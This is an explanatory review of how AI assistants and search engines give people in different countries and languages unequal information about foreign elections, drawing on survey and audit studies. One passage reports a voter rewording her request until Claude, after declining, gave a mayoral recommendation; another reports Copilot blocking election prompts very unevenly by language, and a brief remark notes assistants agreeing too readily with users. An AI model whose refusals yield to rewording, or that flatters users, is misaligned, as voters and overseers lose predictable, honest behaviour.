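# AI Assistants and Unequal Knowledge of Foreign Elections Across Countries and Languages

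## How people learn about elections abroad, and how an AI assistant answers

An AI assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that learns to write by predicting text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Some people ask assistants about politics in countries where they do not live. They mostly learn about elections there from news reports, search results, reference works and official statements. The sources that people in a given place and language can easily reach make up their information environment, which varies greatly between countries. Researchers disagree about whether assistants reduce these differences, increase them, or fill gaps in the available information with one country's or one language's account.

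Suppose a teacher in Ankara asks an assistant, in Turkish, what a candidate for president of Brazil stands for, and a shopkeeper in Delhi asks the same question in Hindi. The asker's country is Turkey in the first case and India in the second. The prompt language, in which the question is written, is Turkish in the first and Hindi in the second. The subject country, whose election they are asking about, is Brazil in both. People easily confuse the asker's country with the prompt language because most people write in the language of the place where they live. But a Turkish speaker in Berlin may ask in Turkish, and a Brazilian in Osaka may ask about Brazil in Portuguese.

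Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, compared search engines and language models in a way that separates the effect of location from that of language. They took 1,901 news events from nine Latin American countries and sent questions about them as four kinds of user: a local, a member of the diaspora, a tourist and a foreigner. The local and the diaspora member share a language, so comparing their results shows the effect of location, while the local and the tourist share a location, so comparing theirs shows the effect of language. A study that translates its questions but sends them all from one address misses the effect of location.

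What people believe about foreign elections has practical effects. Most states let at least some citizens vote from abroad, and these voters help decide an election while living in another country's information environment. In Moldova's presidential run-off of November 2024, Alexandr Stoianoglo won a narrow majority of the votes cast inside the country, but votes from abroad gave Maia Sandu the presidency. Beliefs about an election also matter among people who can't vote in it, because they shape opinions on foreign policy. A German's view on sending weapons to another state may depend on whether they think its government won office fairly. Whether a trade agreement or an alliance seems worth keeping depends on who is likely to govern the partner next and what that party has promised. Governments pay attention to such opinions, so a false belief that a foreign vote was stolen can influence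 foreign policy.

### How many people ask

Only a minority of people get news from AI assistants, but the share is growing quickly. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier. Among people aged 18 to 24 the figure is 17%, compared with 5% in the oldest group. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe, where people already relied more on platforms for their news. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news.

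*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, a Pew Research Center report (Haner, 2026), found that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025. Another 65% never do. The American figure is not comparable with the worldwide one, because the worldwide survey asked about weekly use and the American survey asked about use "sometimes".

Counting only people who use AI for news probably understates how many learn about politics from it. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarizes a survey of nine countries. In the six with data since 2024, 9% of respondents use AI for news, up from 3% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. But 38% had used it in the previous week to get some kind of information, up from 11% in 2024, and someone who asks who is ahead in Brazil may well not think of that as news. People also see AI-generated answers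 without asking for them. In the same survey, 57% had come across them in search results within the week, and *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see them at least sometimes. A search summary is not strictly an assistant, but a model writes it from web pages in much the same way.

The figures on politics come mostly from the United States, and they concern Americans' own elections.

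- In March 2026 about 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 24% said they use them to check facts (Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*).
- In May 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, with young voters and voters of color the most likely to do so (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, on a poll by the firm Change Research).
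- In October 8% of adults were in fact using chatbots for information about the midterm elections, mostly about candidates and issues (Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

The drop from 15% to 8% may mean that plans came to nothing, or only that the pollsters asked different people different questions.

None of these figures counts questions about elections abroad separately, so they don't show how many people resemble the teacher and the shopkeeper, but there are hints. A third of people who use assistants for news told the Reuters Institute that they do so partly to translate news into their preferred language, which suggests that people already read a fair amount of news from other languages. In Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, checking whether a news source is reliable ranks high among the uses.

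### How an answer comes about

An assistant can write from what its model learned before release, or it can search the web first.

Developers train a model by collecting an enormous quantity of text and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. To answer a question, the finished model computes a probability for every possible next word given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. It does not look anything up. The teacher's Turkish question is the beginning of that text, so it makes a Turkish answer likely and also affects which facts and phrases are likely to follow. In further training, developers reward some kinds of answer and discourage others, which determines much of the model's tone and caution about politics.

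A model reproduces a fact more reliably if the fact appears often in its training data. It has no information about events after its developers stopped collecting text, such as a new candidate entering the race.

The training data is therefore the first place where language can change the answer, because some languages make up much more of it than others. English has by far the largest share, Hindi and Turkish have much less, and most of what has been written about a Brazilian politician is in Portuguese. Some of what a model learns in one language carries over into others, so it can answer a question in Hindi even if no Hindi page covers the topic. This transfer is patchy, however. Kerche and colleagues cite a study in which models, asked in Chinese about the color of a wedding dress, frequently gave the Anglo-American answer, white, in fluent Chinese, although the traditional Chinese color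 is red. The source of the text also matters, because in some languages a good part of what is online comes from state-controlled media, outlets whose editorial line a government sets.

A model may also treat the prompt language as a clue to where the asker is. "When is the next election?", asked in Portuguese, has different answers in Brazil, Portugal and Mozambique. *Location Not Found* (2026) tests models on questions like this, whose right answer depends on a place that the wording leaves out. Even an asker who names a foreign country may get an answer fitted to the country that the language suggests, with the wrong voting age or party labels.

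In retrieval, an assistant searches the web and bases its answer on the pages it finds. For a current campaign, this matters more than anything in the training data. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six assistants five-option questions based on same-day BBC reports (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). When they compared the same systems with and without search, 89–97% of answers were right with search and 51–61% without it. Guessing would give 20%. The questions covered all kinds of news, not elections in particular, but a campaign produces the same sort of fresh detail.

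To retrieve sources, the model turns the user's question into one or more short searches, and the language of those searches affects what it finds. A search in Turkish finds what Turkish outlets wrote about the Brazilian candidate, one in Portuguese finds the Brazilian press, and one in English mostly finds international agencies and American or British papers. Some developers let the model choose the language. In *MARS* (2026), a project that trains search agents on Wikipedia in several languages, the instructions describe the question's language as "a useful starting point" and let the agent search in others.

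Models often search in the wrong languages. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 200 research puzzles that required looking up names in at least two languages. The best model solved 69.7%. About two thirds of the errors that the researchers could classify came from a failure to search in all the languages needed. In 37.8% of errors the model searched in some of the necessary languages but missed others, in 22.2% it left the prompt language for a wrong one, and in only 5.8% it stuck to the prompt language or fell back on English. These puzzles are harder than most questions about a presidential candidate, whose name appears in many scripts, so the error rates are a poor guide to how models handle famous politicians. They may be closer to the rates for questions about a regional governor or a minor party.

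The search engine then returns a ranked list. Kerche and colleagues explain that assistants generally do not index the web themselves but send queries to a search engine through a programming interface. If that engine adapts its results to the user's country or language, the adaptation can affect the answer. The model then picks which pages to use from the list, and may apply its own criteria, such as skipping paywalled articles or preferring sites its developers trust. In the Latin American tests, domestic news made up 41.3% of what locals got from search engines when asking about their own country, and the share from language models was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. Suzgun and colleagues found that assistants answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. They also found that different assistants used markedly different sources for the same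 events, so two people can get different information depending on which assistant they use.

Next the model takes the question and the chosen pages as one long text and continues it with a summary in the prompt language. This step determines which of the candidate's proposals appear, whether the summary mentions a court case, and whether it calls a disputed event a coup or a protest. Summaries tend to reduce the several viewpoints in their sources to one, according to research that Kerche and colleagues review. Readers seldom check the sources themselves. The Reuters Institute found that in 27 countries 9% of respondents use assistants for news, and only 4% say that they always or often click through to the original.

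An assistant may also refuse to answer. Developers train models to hold back on some political questions, and some add a separate filter that blocks the question or the answer. These filters can work very unevenly. The 2025 audit *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* found that Microsoft's Copilot blocked 93% of prompts about the EU election in English but 23% in Greek. For the US election, the rates ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German, so someone asking in German was much more likely to get an answer than an American asking in English. Blocking also depended on which election the prompt was about. For matched prompts in Dutch, Copilot blocked 39% of those about the EU election and 74% of those about the US election. These figures are for an earlier version of Copilot, and its current rates may differ.

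Rewording a request can be enough to get past a refusal. *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer about Americans' own elections, describes a Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined. She then asked for links to respected progressive groups and for strategic options, and got voter guides, a description of each race and a recommendation for mayor. Someone writing in a second language about a foreign party system is less likely to find wording that works.

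### Three kinds of inequality

The teacher and the shopkeeper can thus receive unequal answers, which may differ in how much information they contain, whose account they give, or how fairly they treat the candidate's rivals.

Differences in how much people know are the easiest to measure. A knowledge gap is a difference in how much two populations correctly know about the same election. If the Turkish answer mentions that the candidate has changed parties and the Hindi answer leaves it out, the shopkeeper knows less, and a researcher can show this by asking both readers the same factual questions.

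Two people can know equally much about a foreign election but have learned it from different sources. A Brazilian newspaper, an American news agency and a government's foreign broadcaster may all report a candidate's record accurately, but they will still disagree on what the election is about. One leads with crime, another with the exchange rate or the Amazon, and each describes the candidate's politics in its own terms. Counting an AI assistant's correct answers does not measure this inequality in whose account people get.

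An answer that describes one candidate's program but the rival's criminal charges is unbalanced even if everything in it is true, and the imbalance may change with the prompt language. Evidence on related questions is mixed. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' measured ideology shifts when researchers use a questionnaire's official version in another language, while *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports only marginal changes in models' preferences between countries when the prompts are in Russian, French or Chinese instead of English.

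Improving an answer in one of these respects can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. An assistant that refuses to discuss any candidate is perfectly balanced, but its users learn nothing about the candidates. One that bases both the Turkish and the Hindi answer on the same three English-language articles may completely close the knowledge gap between the teacher in Ankara and the shopkeeper in Delhi, while giving both the English-language press's account of Brazil. Drawing on the Turkish press for the teacher and the Indian press for the shopkeeper would give each a more local account, though the one whose press had covered Brazil less would learn less.

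## What news media and search engines gave people in different countries before assistants

An assistant could narrow or widen the gap between the teacher in Ankara and the shopkeeper in Delhi, depending on what they would have read about Brazil without it. Until recently, they relied on the news they followed and the pages a search engine listed. Both differed by country and language long before chatbots existed.

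### Foreign news and public knowledge

News travels mostly from powerful countries to weaker ones. Media researchers explain this with world-system theory, which Immanuel Wallerstein set out in 1974 and which divides the world into a powerful core and a dependent periphery. *Search Engines as “Globalizing Machines”* (Kravets, 2024) reviews their findings. News organizations in core countries largely determine which stories cross borders, and they have kept this advantage as news moved online. A country gets more foreign coverage if it is large, rich or militarily strong, if it is near the audience or shares its culture and history, or if it suffers a war or natural disaster. Running an international broadcaster, such as the BBC, Al Jazeera or Russia's RT, also helps. On this account, an American presidential race should reach news audiences nearly everywhere, while an election in Mozambique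 should get little notice outside southern Africa unless it ends in violence.

The amount of foreign news in a country's media seems to affect what its people know about other countries. In 2009 James Curran, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues compared news coverage and public knowledge in the United States, Britain, Denmark and Finland. Americans did much worse than the Europeans on international questions, and about two thirds could not pick out Nicolas Sarkozy as the president of France from five answers. The researchers linked this to television, because public-service broadcasters gave more time to foreign news than the commercial American networks did. Toril Aalberg and colleagues extended the comparison to eleven countries in 2013. They found that television that depended more on the market carried less foreign news, and that this news was softer. The public also tended to know more about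 foreign affairs where broadcasters offered more serious international news.

A comparison of a few countries can't show that television caused the difference, since the countries also differ in schooling, size and dependence on their neighbors. The surveys also measure only the most basic gaps in knowledge. Someone who can name the French president may not know what the candidates disagreed about.

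### How search engines fit results to a place and a language

Someone who wants more than the evening news offers can search the web. A search engine finds far more pages than fit on one screen, so it has to filter them. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018), a study of Google results before Germany's 2017 federal election, lists the user's language among the most important filters, along with how recent and how popular a page is. The engine can also favor pages about the user's region, even if the search doesn't mention it. It infers the location from the device's IP address, a phone's location data or the user's profile. Localization covers both the language filter and the regional one. It differs from personalization, which fits results to one person's interests and past behavior.

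A search engine can show local pages only if they exist. In *Digital hegemonies*, Ballatore, Graham and Sen (2017) searched Google for capital cities in 144 countries and recorded where the results came from. People in rich, well-connected countries got more pages from their own country, and people in poor, badly connected ones got more pages from elsewhere. Dempsey reports in *Digital Hegemony*, an article about the study, that the United States supplied over half of the content on Google's first page for 61 countries. Ballatore and colleagues found that a country's scientific output and the size of its publishing industry were fairly strong predictors of how local its results were, which suggests that the main cause is how much each country publishes.

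Countries that share a language can still get unequal search results. Kravets describes a small test in which the researcher Richard Rogers searched Google for the word "diversity" in Spain and in 18 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. The Latin American results regularly included sources from Spain, but the results in Spain included none from Latin America. Changing the language of the query can have a much larger effect. In a study of image searches about COVID-19, also in Kravets's review, English queries sent from Italy returned Italian websites 11% of the time, while Italian queries did so 93% of the time.

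Most of this research is about how people find information on their own country or on general topics. When people search for a foreign election, localized search results can't make up for thin coverage. If Turkish-language outlets have published little on Brazil, someone searching in Turkish will find little.

### Belarus's 2020 election on Google

The most detailed study of foreign sources in election searches concerns Belarus. It covers voters' own national election rather than a foreign one, but much of what Google showed them came from abroad.

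Alexander Lukashenko had ruled Belarus since 1994. In 2020 the authorities arrested one challenger, Viktor Babariko, and another, Valeriy Tsepkalo, fled the country. The opposition united behind Svetlana Tikhanovskaya. Officials announced that Lukashenko had won 80% of the vote and Tikhanovskaya 10%. Mass protests followed, and the government brutally suppressed them. Russia's leadership backed Lukashenko, while Western governments tended to support the opposition.

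From June 9 to October 9, Kravets ran the same 42 searches on Google's Belarusian site every day at six in the evening. Half were in Russian, and the other half were the same terms in Belarusian. Some were general, such as "2020 election Belarus", and others named one of the four main candidates. The searches used Belarusian internet addresses and browsers with no history, so that the results would reflect place and language but not any individual's habits. Kravets left out August 9 to 11, when an internet shutdown kept ordinary Belarusians from searching. Over the remaining 120 days, Kravets collected the top ten results of each search, 50,400 in total. Kravets and a second coder then sorted the 295 websites in these results by country and political affiliation.

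Foreign sites supplied 63% of the results for Russian queries and 54% for Belarusian ones. Western outlets such as the BBC, Germany's Deutsche Welle and the US-funded Radio Svaboda made up 28.5% of all results, and Russian outlets 15.5%. Belarusian sites accounted for about 41%, roughly two thirds of it from independent outlets. The remaining 15% or so came from sites such as Wikipedia, which the foreign total includes. Excluding them, foreign sites supplied only slightly more results than Belarusian ones.

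The foreign outlets that appeared in search results depended on the language of the query. Sites that the Russian state or its allies control, which Kravets calls Kremlin-affiliated, supplied 23% of the results for queries in Russian and 4% for queries in Belarusian. This difference matters because 71% of Belarusians mainly use Russian.

Search results also depended on whom people looked up. For searches about opposition candidates, independent Belarusian sites supplied 38% of results, Western broadcasters 34% and Kremlin-affiliated sites 13%. Belarusian state media supplied only 0.2%, because they barely reported on these candidates. For Russian-language searches about Lukashenko, Kremlin-affiliated sites supplied 32% and Western broadcasters 20%. Belarusians who looked up a candidate were likely to find coverage from that candidate's foreign sympathizers. However, Kravets inferred the slant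 of these pages from who published them, without analyzing what they said about the candidates.

Google's ranking is secret, so Kravets can only suggest why foreign outlets did so well. They have more money to spend on fast websites and search engine optimization. Google also ranks pages partly by how many other sites link to them, which favors outlets with a large international audience.

Kravets then asks whether foreign outlets should have any part in a national election. They may crowd out domestic voices and give foreign governments a way to distort the debate or interfere with the vote. But the usual standards for diverse news assume a democracy with a free press. Where the government censors newspapers and television, a search engine that lists foreign outlets may be one of the few places where people can easily find criticism of the president. Kravets concludes that Google worked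 as a "democratizing machine" in Belarus and that blocking it would deprive Belarusians of an important source of news. Kravets adds that Google would ideally show no Kremlin-affiliated sites.

This conclusion is plausible for Belarus in 2020, but it does not give a general rule about foreign sources. Kravets counts the Western share as a gain and the Russian share as a danger because of what each side supported. A search engine applying the same reasoning elsewhere would have to decide which foreign governments support democracy in each election. The study also can't show that voters were better informed, since it recorded what Google listed and not what people opened or believed.

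### Searching from different countries in the same language

In Belarus, searching in Russian brought up far more Kremlin-affiliated sites than searching in Belarusian. Toepfl, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023), in *Googling in Russian Abroad*, tested whether the same happens to Russian speakers elsewhere. In November 2020 they ran four Google searches about COVID-19, its origin and conspiracy theories about it, in Russian and in English, from Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Germany and the United States. They repeated the searches every three days and collected the top 20 results each time, 8,800 in all.

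Kremlin-affiliated sites supplied 33.1% of the results for Russian queries and 3.8% for English ones. Conspiracy theories that the page did not debunk were about equally common in both languages, at just under 7%, but they blamed different people. Among these conspiracy pages, 35.5% of those returned for Russian queries accused Americans of being behind the pandemic, compared with 5.8% for English queries. All the Russian-query pages that made this accusation came from Kremlin-affiliated sites.

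The searcher's country made much less difference. Russian speakers in Germany, Belarus and the United States saw roughly the same mix as those in Russia. The exception was Ukraine, where Russian queries returned fewer conspiracy theories and none that blamed the United States. Ukraine blocked the Russian search engine Yandex, Russian social networks and many Russian news sites after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the researchers think these blocks also changed what Google showed. They also cite a finding that location made little difference on Baidu, China's main search engine, which returned almost identical results for politically sensitive events inside and outside the country. Chinese censorship therefore still affected the results of people who left China but kept searching on Baidu in Chinese.

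Toepfl and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for other topics, such as Crimea or energy policy, but they did not test any election. Their results also predate the European Union's 2022 sanctions against RT, which cover search engines, so a Russian speaker in Germany might see fewer RT pages today. The problem they identify with the rest of the Russian web may well remain. Google promised in 2017 to rank RT and another Kremlin outlet, Sputnik, lower, but it took no comparable steps against Russian domestic media close to the Kremlin.

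Location can matter a great deal, however, when outlets from many countries publish in the language of the search. Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Gatekeeping*. In the spring of 2024, they programmed browsers to act like users in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York. On Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, they ran 27 searches about the war between Israel and Hamas and 27 on everyday matters such as how to tie a tie. Most of the searches were in English. One set of browsers differed only in location. A second was also set to the main language of each place, and a third had visited 20 news pages beforehand.

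The researchers compared lists of results using a measure that counts shared links and gives most weight to those near the top, where people click. Lists from different countries differed more than lists from the same country, and this effect was stronger for the conflict than for everyday searches. Adding the browser language increased the differences further, especially on Google. Browsing history seemed to add a little more, but this was statistically significant only for Google, which denies using it for people who aren't logged in. Yahoo says it uses browsing history, but its results varied least.

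The researchers also tested whether the news articles in these results favored one side by having ChatGPT and paid human readers rate each article on a scale from pro-Israel to pro-Palestinian. The top three results on Google and DuckDuckGo leaned more toward Israel than the results as a whole, by an amount that depended on the user's location. Google showed users in Israel and the United States fewer pro-Palestinian articles among its top three. The exact proportions are uncertain because ChatGPT and the human readers often disagreed, with ChatGPT rating many more articles neutral. The researchers also had no internet addresses in the Palestinian territories, Lebanon or Iran, where results might have differed most.

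The two studies seem to disagree about location partly because they measured different things. Toepfl and colleagues looked at who controlled the sites and what the pages claimed, which can stay the same even if every link changes. Damião and colleagues mainly compared the links themselves. The languages also differ. Russia dominates news in Russian, so a search engine that adapts its results to Germany has few Russian-language German outlets to offer. In English, it can choose among outlets in dozens of countries.

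### The European and American elections of 2024

Some of the same researchers applied these methods to elections in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), which examined four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo) and two assistants (ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot). They collected the search results in the days before the European Parliament election of June 2024 and the US presidential election that November, using automated browsers to simulate users in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal, and in 15 American counties. This is again evidence about people's own elections, although the European one comes closer to a foreign election because "Who is going to win?" is a question about 27 countries.

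For the European election, the browsers sent six neutral searches from all five countries, first in English and a day later in each country's main language. The researchers measured the overlap between two countries' results by dividing the number of websites that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. On Google, the average overlap between countries was 0.58 in English and 0.11 in the local languages. If each list held eight different sites, two countries would share about six of them in English and fewer than two in the local languages. The average also fell from 0.61 to 0.13 on Bing, from 0.67 to 0.15 on DuckDuckGo and from 0.80 to 0.17 on Yahoo. The local-language averages are this low even though they include Austria and Germany, which share a language. By comparison, Google users in different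 American counties, all searching in English about the presidential election, had an average overlap of 0.82.

Search results with little overlap may still teach people the same things. Krafft and colleagues point out that this is possible even though results in different languages cannot overlap. A Polish and a Portuguese newspaper, for example, may both be translating the same news agency. When Damião and colleagues compared only the kinds of site, such as news, government or reference, the overlap on Google fell less sharply, from 0.76 in English to 0.51 in the local languages. There is still a real difference in whose reporting people read about the same election.

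To measure political balance, the researchers counted mentions of parties, politicians and European party groups in the headlines and web addresses of search results and in assistants' full answers. GPT-4o, a language model, identified the names, and people checked all the European ones. The researchers then sorted the parties into five families, from radical left to radical right, mostly following a survey of political scientists. Because the share of mentions each family should get is disputed, they compared its actual share with three benchmarks: its share of seats in the polls, its share of seats after the 2019 election, and its share of party mentions in about 21,500 news items from popular outlets. The table shows how many percentage points each family's share of mentions was above or below each benchmark.

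| | Media coverage | Polls | 2019 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical right, Google | +16.8 | +24.5 | +31.8 |
| Radical right, ChatGPT | +2.3 | +10.0 | +17.3 |
| Radical right, Copilot | −7.9 | −0.3 | +7.0 |
| Greens, Google | −2.6 | −2.0 | −5.9 |
| Greens, ChatGPT | +10.4 | +11.0 | +7.1 |
| Greens, Copilot | +17.4 | +18.1 | +14.1 |

Nearly half of all mentions on Google went to the radical right, a category in which the researchers also included some regional and religious parties. In four of the five countries, the media already gave these parties more attention than their electoral strength would suggest, and Google's results gave them even more. The researchers did not measure tone, so a headline about a scandal counts as much as one about a party's program. When they treated each search as a single observation, Google's excess of radical-right mentions stayed about as large but was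 no longer statistically significant, while the excess on DuckDuckGo and Yahoo remained significant against every benchmark.

The assistants' answers were closer to the benchmarks on the radical right, but they mentioned the Greens more than any benchmark would predict. This may be partly because a full list counts every party group equally, whatever its size. One of the questions was "What are the European Parliament parties?", and the parliament had seven party groups. An assistant that lists all seven gives the Greens one mention in seven, about 14%, although polls projected that they would win only about 8% of the seats. The same list gives the radical right two mentions in seven, because it had two groups.

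The sample of assistants' answers is also small, with 128 for the European election and 77 for the American one. None of ChatGPT's differences from the three benchmarks was statistically significant when the researchers treated each question as one observation. It is unclear which version of ChatGPT they tested for the European election, because the main text names GPT-4o but the appendix lists the older GPT-3.5 and dates some of the answers to June 2025, a year after the vote. Copilot could search the web and ChatGPT could not, so the two also differed in the campaign information available to them. The figures describe only the versions tested, which developers have since replaced several times.

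For the American election, all four search engines mentioned the two parties about equally often, and so did both assistants in the rare cases when they named a party. The researchers therefore also asked which issues mattered most, and used surveys to measure how much more each issue mattered to one party's voters than to the other's. On Google, 83% of the issues mentioned mattered more to Republicans. Excluding the economy, which voters of both parties care about, the figure was 62%. Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo gave more space to issues that mattered slightly more to Democrats. ChatGPT mentioned issues roughly in proportion to how much they mattered to the public as a whole, so Americans who asked it in November 2024 what the election was about got a different list of issues from those who asked Google.

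## Three views of what assistants do to the gap

Some researchers and commentators expect assistants to narrow knowledge gaps, and some expect them to widen the gaps. Others think people will learn more than before, but will learn one country's or one language's version of events. Few of these writers discuss foreign elections. Most write about voters in a single country or the quality of AI in small languages, so applying their arguments to the teacher in Ankara and the shopkeeper in Delhi requires extrapolation.

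### The case that assistants narrow the gap

Learning about politics takes effort, so most people rely on shortcuts, such as a party's name or the opinion of someone they trust. These shortcuts work badly for a foreign election. A reader in Ankara may not know whether a Brazilian party is on the left or the right, and the articles that would explain it are mostly in Portuguese. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes language models as "political intermediaries", which help people understand political information, put their own views into words and deal with public institutions. On this account, they matter because they reduce the effort that keeps people from following politics closely.

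An assistant can read the Portuguese article, answer in Turkish and explain who the parties are, and the basic versions cost nothing. Many people who use assistants for news want this kind of help. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of them gave a wish for more depth or explanation as a reason, and 35% said they wanted to compile stories from different outlets. The places where use is growing also fit the optimistic view. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* points out that weekly use for news is not rising in Britain and the United States, although it is rising worldwide. (Pew's survey did find an increase among Americans, but it asked a different question.)

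In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Matthews argues that language models make people's beliefs more alike, because developers train them on very similar text and because a model answers a short question in much the same way whoever asks it. American network television had the same effect when three channels supplied most of the evening news. By contrast, the printing press made beliefs more varied by letting 16th-century readers compare texts and notice contradictions, and social media do so by showing each user a different selection of posts. In one of Matthews's examples, users of the social network X asked Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, about a video of an immigration agent fatally shooting a driver in Minneapolis. Grok answered that the driver had not tried to run the agent over, which many conservatives in the discussion did not want to hear. Matthews reports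 that rival models gave similar answers.

The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved power from experts to the public, whereas language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). He calls this effect "technocratising", a word that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* traces to an essay of March 2026.

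If the same holds across borders, the teacher and the shopkeeper should get roughly the same facts about Brazil, and those facts should be closer to what specialists believe than to local rumor. Matthews is not fully confident in the general theory, mainly because assistants can be too quick to agree with users and may even support delusions in long conversations. Applying the theory to foreign elections also assumes that an answer stays much the same when the language of the question changes, which Matthews doesn't test.

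Optimists also argue that assistants reach people who would never consult a specialist source. The best evidence comes from a study of a domestic election, Germany's 2025 federal election. Germans who are unsure how to vote can use the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application that compares their views with the parties' positions. But the heaviest users of such tools are young, highly educated and very interested in politics, so the tools mostly help people who need little help. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, argue that assistants could reach a much wider public, because they are built into apps that people already use and let them say in their own words what matters to them.

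Atkinson and Saproza tested whether the advice would be good, using survey answers from 6,022 people who had already voted in the election. The survey covered taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy. For each issue, voters placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 and rated its importance from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in files of 20 voters each, without any information on age or education, and asked it which party each voter should support. They say the advice was based only on policy preferences and priorities, but they also report that the files listed the party each person had voted for, which could have influenced the advice. No voter received the advice, so the study is a simulation.

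To score a recommendation, the researchers calculated how well the party's positions matched the voter's, using placements of the parties by political scientists:

congruence = −Σ (importance of the issue × distance between voter and party on it)

A perfect match scores zero. Suppose a voter stands at 9 on immigration, rates the issue 5 for importance and supports a party that stands at 6. The distance is 3, which is multiplied by the importance of 5, so this issue lowers the score by 15.

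For just over half of the voters, Gemini chose a party that matched their views better than the one they had voted for. For just over a third it chose the same party, and for about 12% it chose a worse match. The average gain was 7.84 points, which is like bringing voter and party about 1.5 points closer on an issue of the highest importance. In the researchers' statistical model, the gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

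Atkinson and Saproza also calculated the best possible match for each voter, as a stand-in for a conventional voting advice application. Gemini recommended a party that matched less well for 32% of voters. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, although the AfD was the best match for 19% and 15% had voted for it. It recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2%, although that party was the best match for 5%. In most of its errors, Gemini chose the wrong party within the correct political camp. The researchers suggest that it may favor the AfD because the party gets so much attention that it appears more often in the training data. If so, the problem could be worse for a foreign election, where an assistant's user may have heard of only one or two parties and can't tell that the others are missing.

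The larger gains among uninterested and less educated voters are the most encouraging result for the optimists, but they depend on what counts as a gain. People vote for many reasons besides these three issues, and someone who chose a party for its leader or record can count as badly matched. The study also shows only how much people would gain if they asked and followed the advice, not how many would ask.

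### The case that assistants widen the gap

In the late 1940s, a campaign tried to teach the people of Cincinnati about the United Nations. It mostly reached the better educated, the young and men, while its main targets ignored it. *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (Tichenor, Donohue and Olien, 1970) cites this campaign in support of the knowledge gap hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, as more information about a subject flows through the mass media, people of higher social status pick it up faster than people of lower status, so the gap between them grows. This implies that people of lower status gain less knowledge, not that they lose any.

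Tichenor and colleagues used education as their measure of status and offered five reasons for the effect. Educated people read and understand more easily. They already know more about public affairs, so they notice a new report and can make sense of it. They have more acquaintances to discuss it with. They are more likely to seek out such information, and people's existing beliefs also affect what they take in and remember. Finally, most news about public affairs appeared in print, and newspapers were written for educated readers.

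The evidence included American polls between 1949 and 1965, in which the share of college-educated people who expected a moon landing rose from under 20% to over 80%, while the share among people with only a grade-school education reached just 38%. During a newspaper strike in 1959, college-educated people in the affected town scored only 0.44 questions higher than people with a high school education on an 11-question test of current events. In a nearby town that still had its paper, the difference was 1.08. When 600 people in Minneapolis and St. Paul read science articles and described what they remembered, education mattered more for topics that had often been on the front page, although some of these differences were small enough to be chance.

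Tichenor and colleagues were cautious about these results. The polls did not measure how much news people had seen, and the two towns in the strike study differed in wealth and industry. Their hypothesis also concerned groups within one society, though several of the five reasons could apply to a gap between Turkey and India. For example, people in a country whose press covers Brazil well will recognize the candidates' names and have more to ask about.

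Later studies found that the gap doesn't always grow. *Knowledge gap effects in a health information campaign* reports that in one community, education predicted what people knew about heart disease before the campaign but not afterwards. After the campaign, people's age and how threatened they felt by a heart attack predicted their knowledge, which suggests that a strong motive to learn can make up for less schooling. Tichenor and colleagues had suggested that gaps may close if the media stay with a subject long enough, and that television might be a "knowledge leveler", since its use depends less on education. Support for this has been mixed. A 2005 study, *Education, Need for Cognition, and Campaign Interest as Moderators of News Effects*, only partly replicated findings that television news helps the less educated most.

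The broadest summary, Lind and Boomgaarden's *What we do and don't know* (2019), is a meta-analysis of research from 1966 to 2018. It found overall support for the knowledge gap hypothesis. Television kept gaps about the same size, while print and especially online media seemed to widen them. However, education was linked to knowledge only on subjects that were not politically contested, which limits what the hypothesis can predict about elections. For example, education may well help explain who knows the date of Brazil's vote, but may not explain who believes the vote was stolen.

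An assistant removes some of the obstacles that Tichenor and colleagues listed. It can write as simply as the user likes and supply the background that a newspaper takes for granted. But it only answers people who ask. Someone watching the evening news in the 1970s might learn about a French election while waiting for the weather forecast. An assistant's user must already be curious about the election, and curious people tend to be well informed. The Reuters Institute found that 19% of people who are extremely interested in news use chatbots for news each week, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, concludes that the people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged. These findings are evidence against the claim that assistants reach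 the people whom the Wahl-O-Mat misses.

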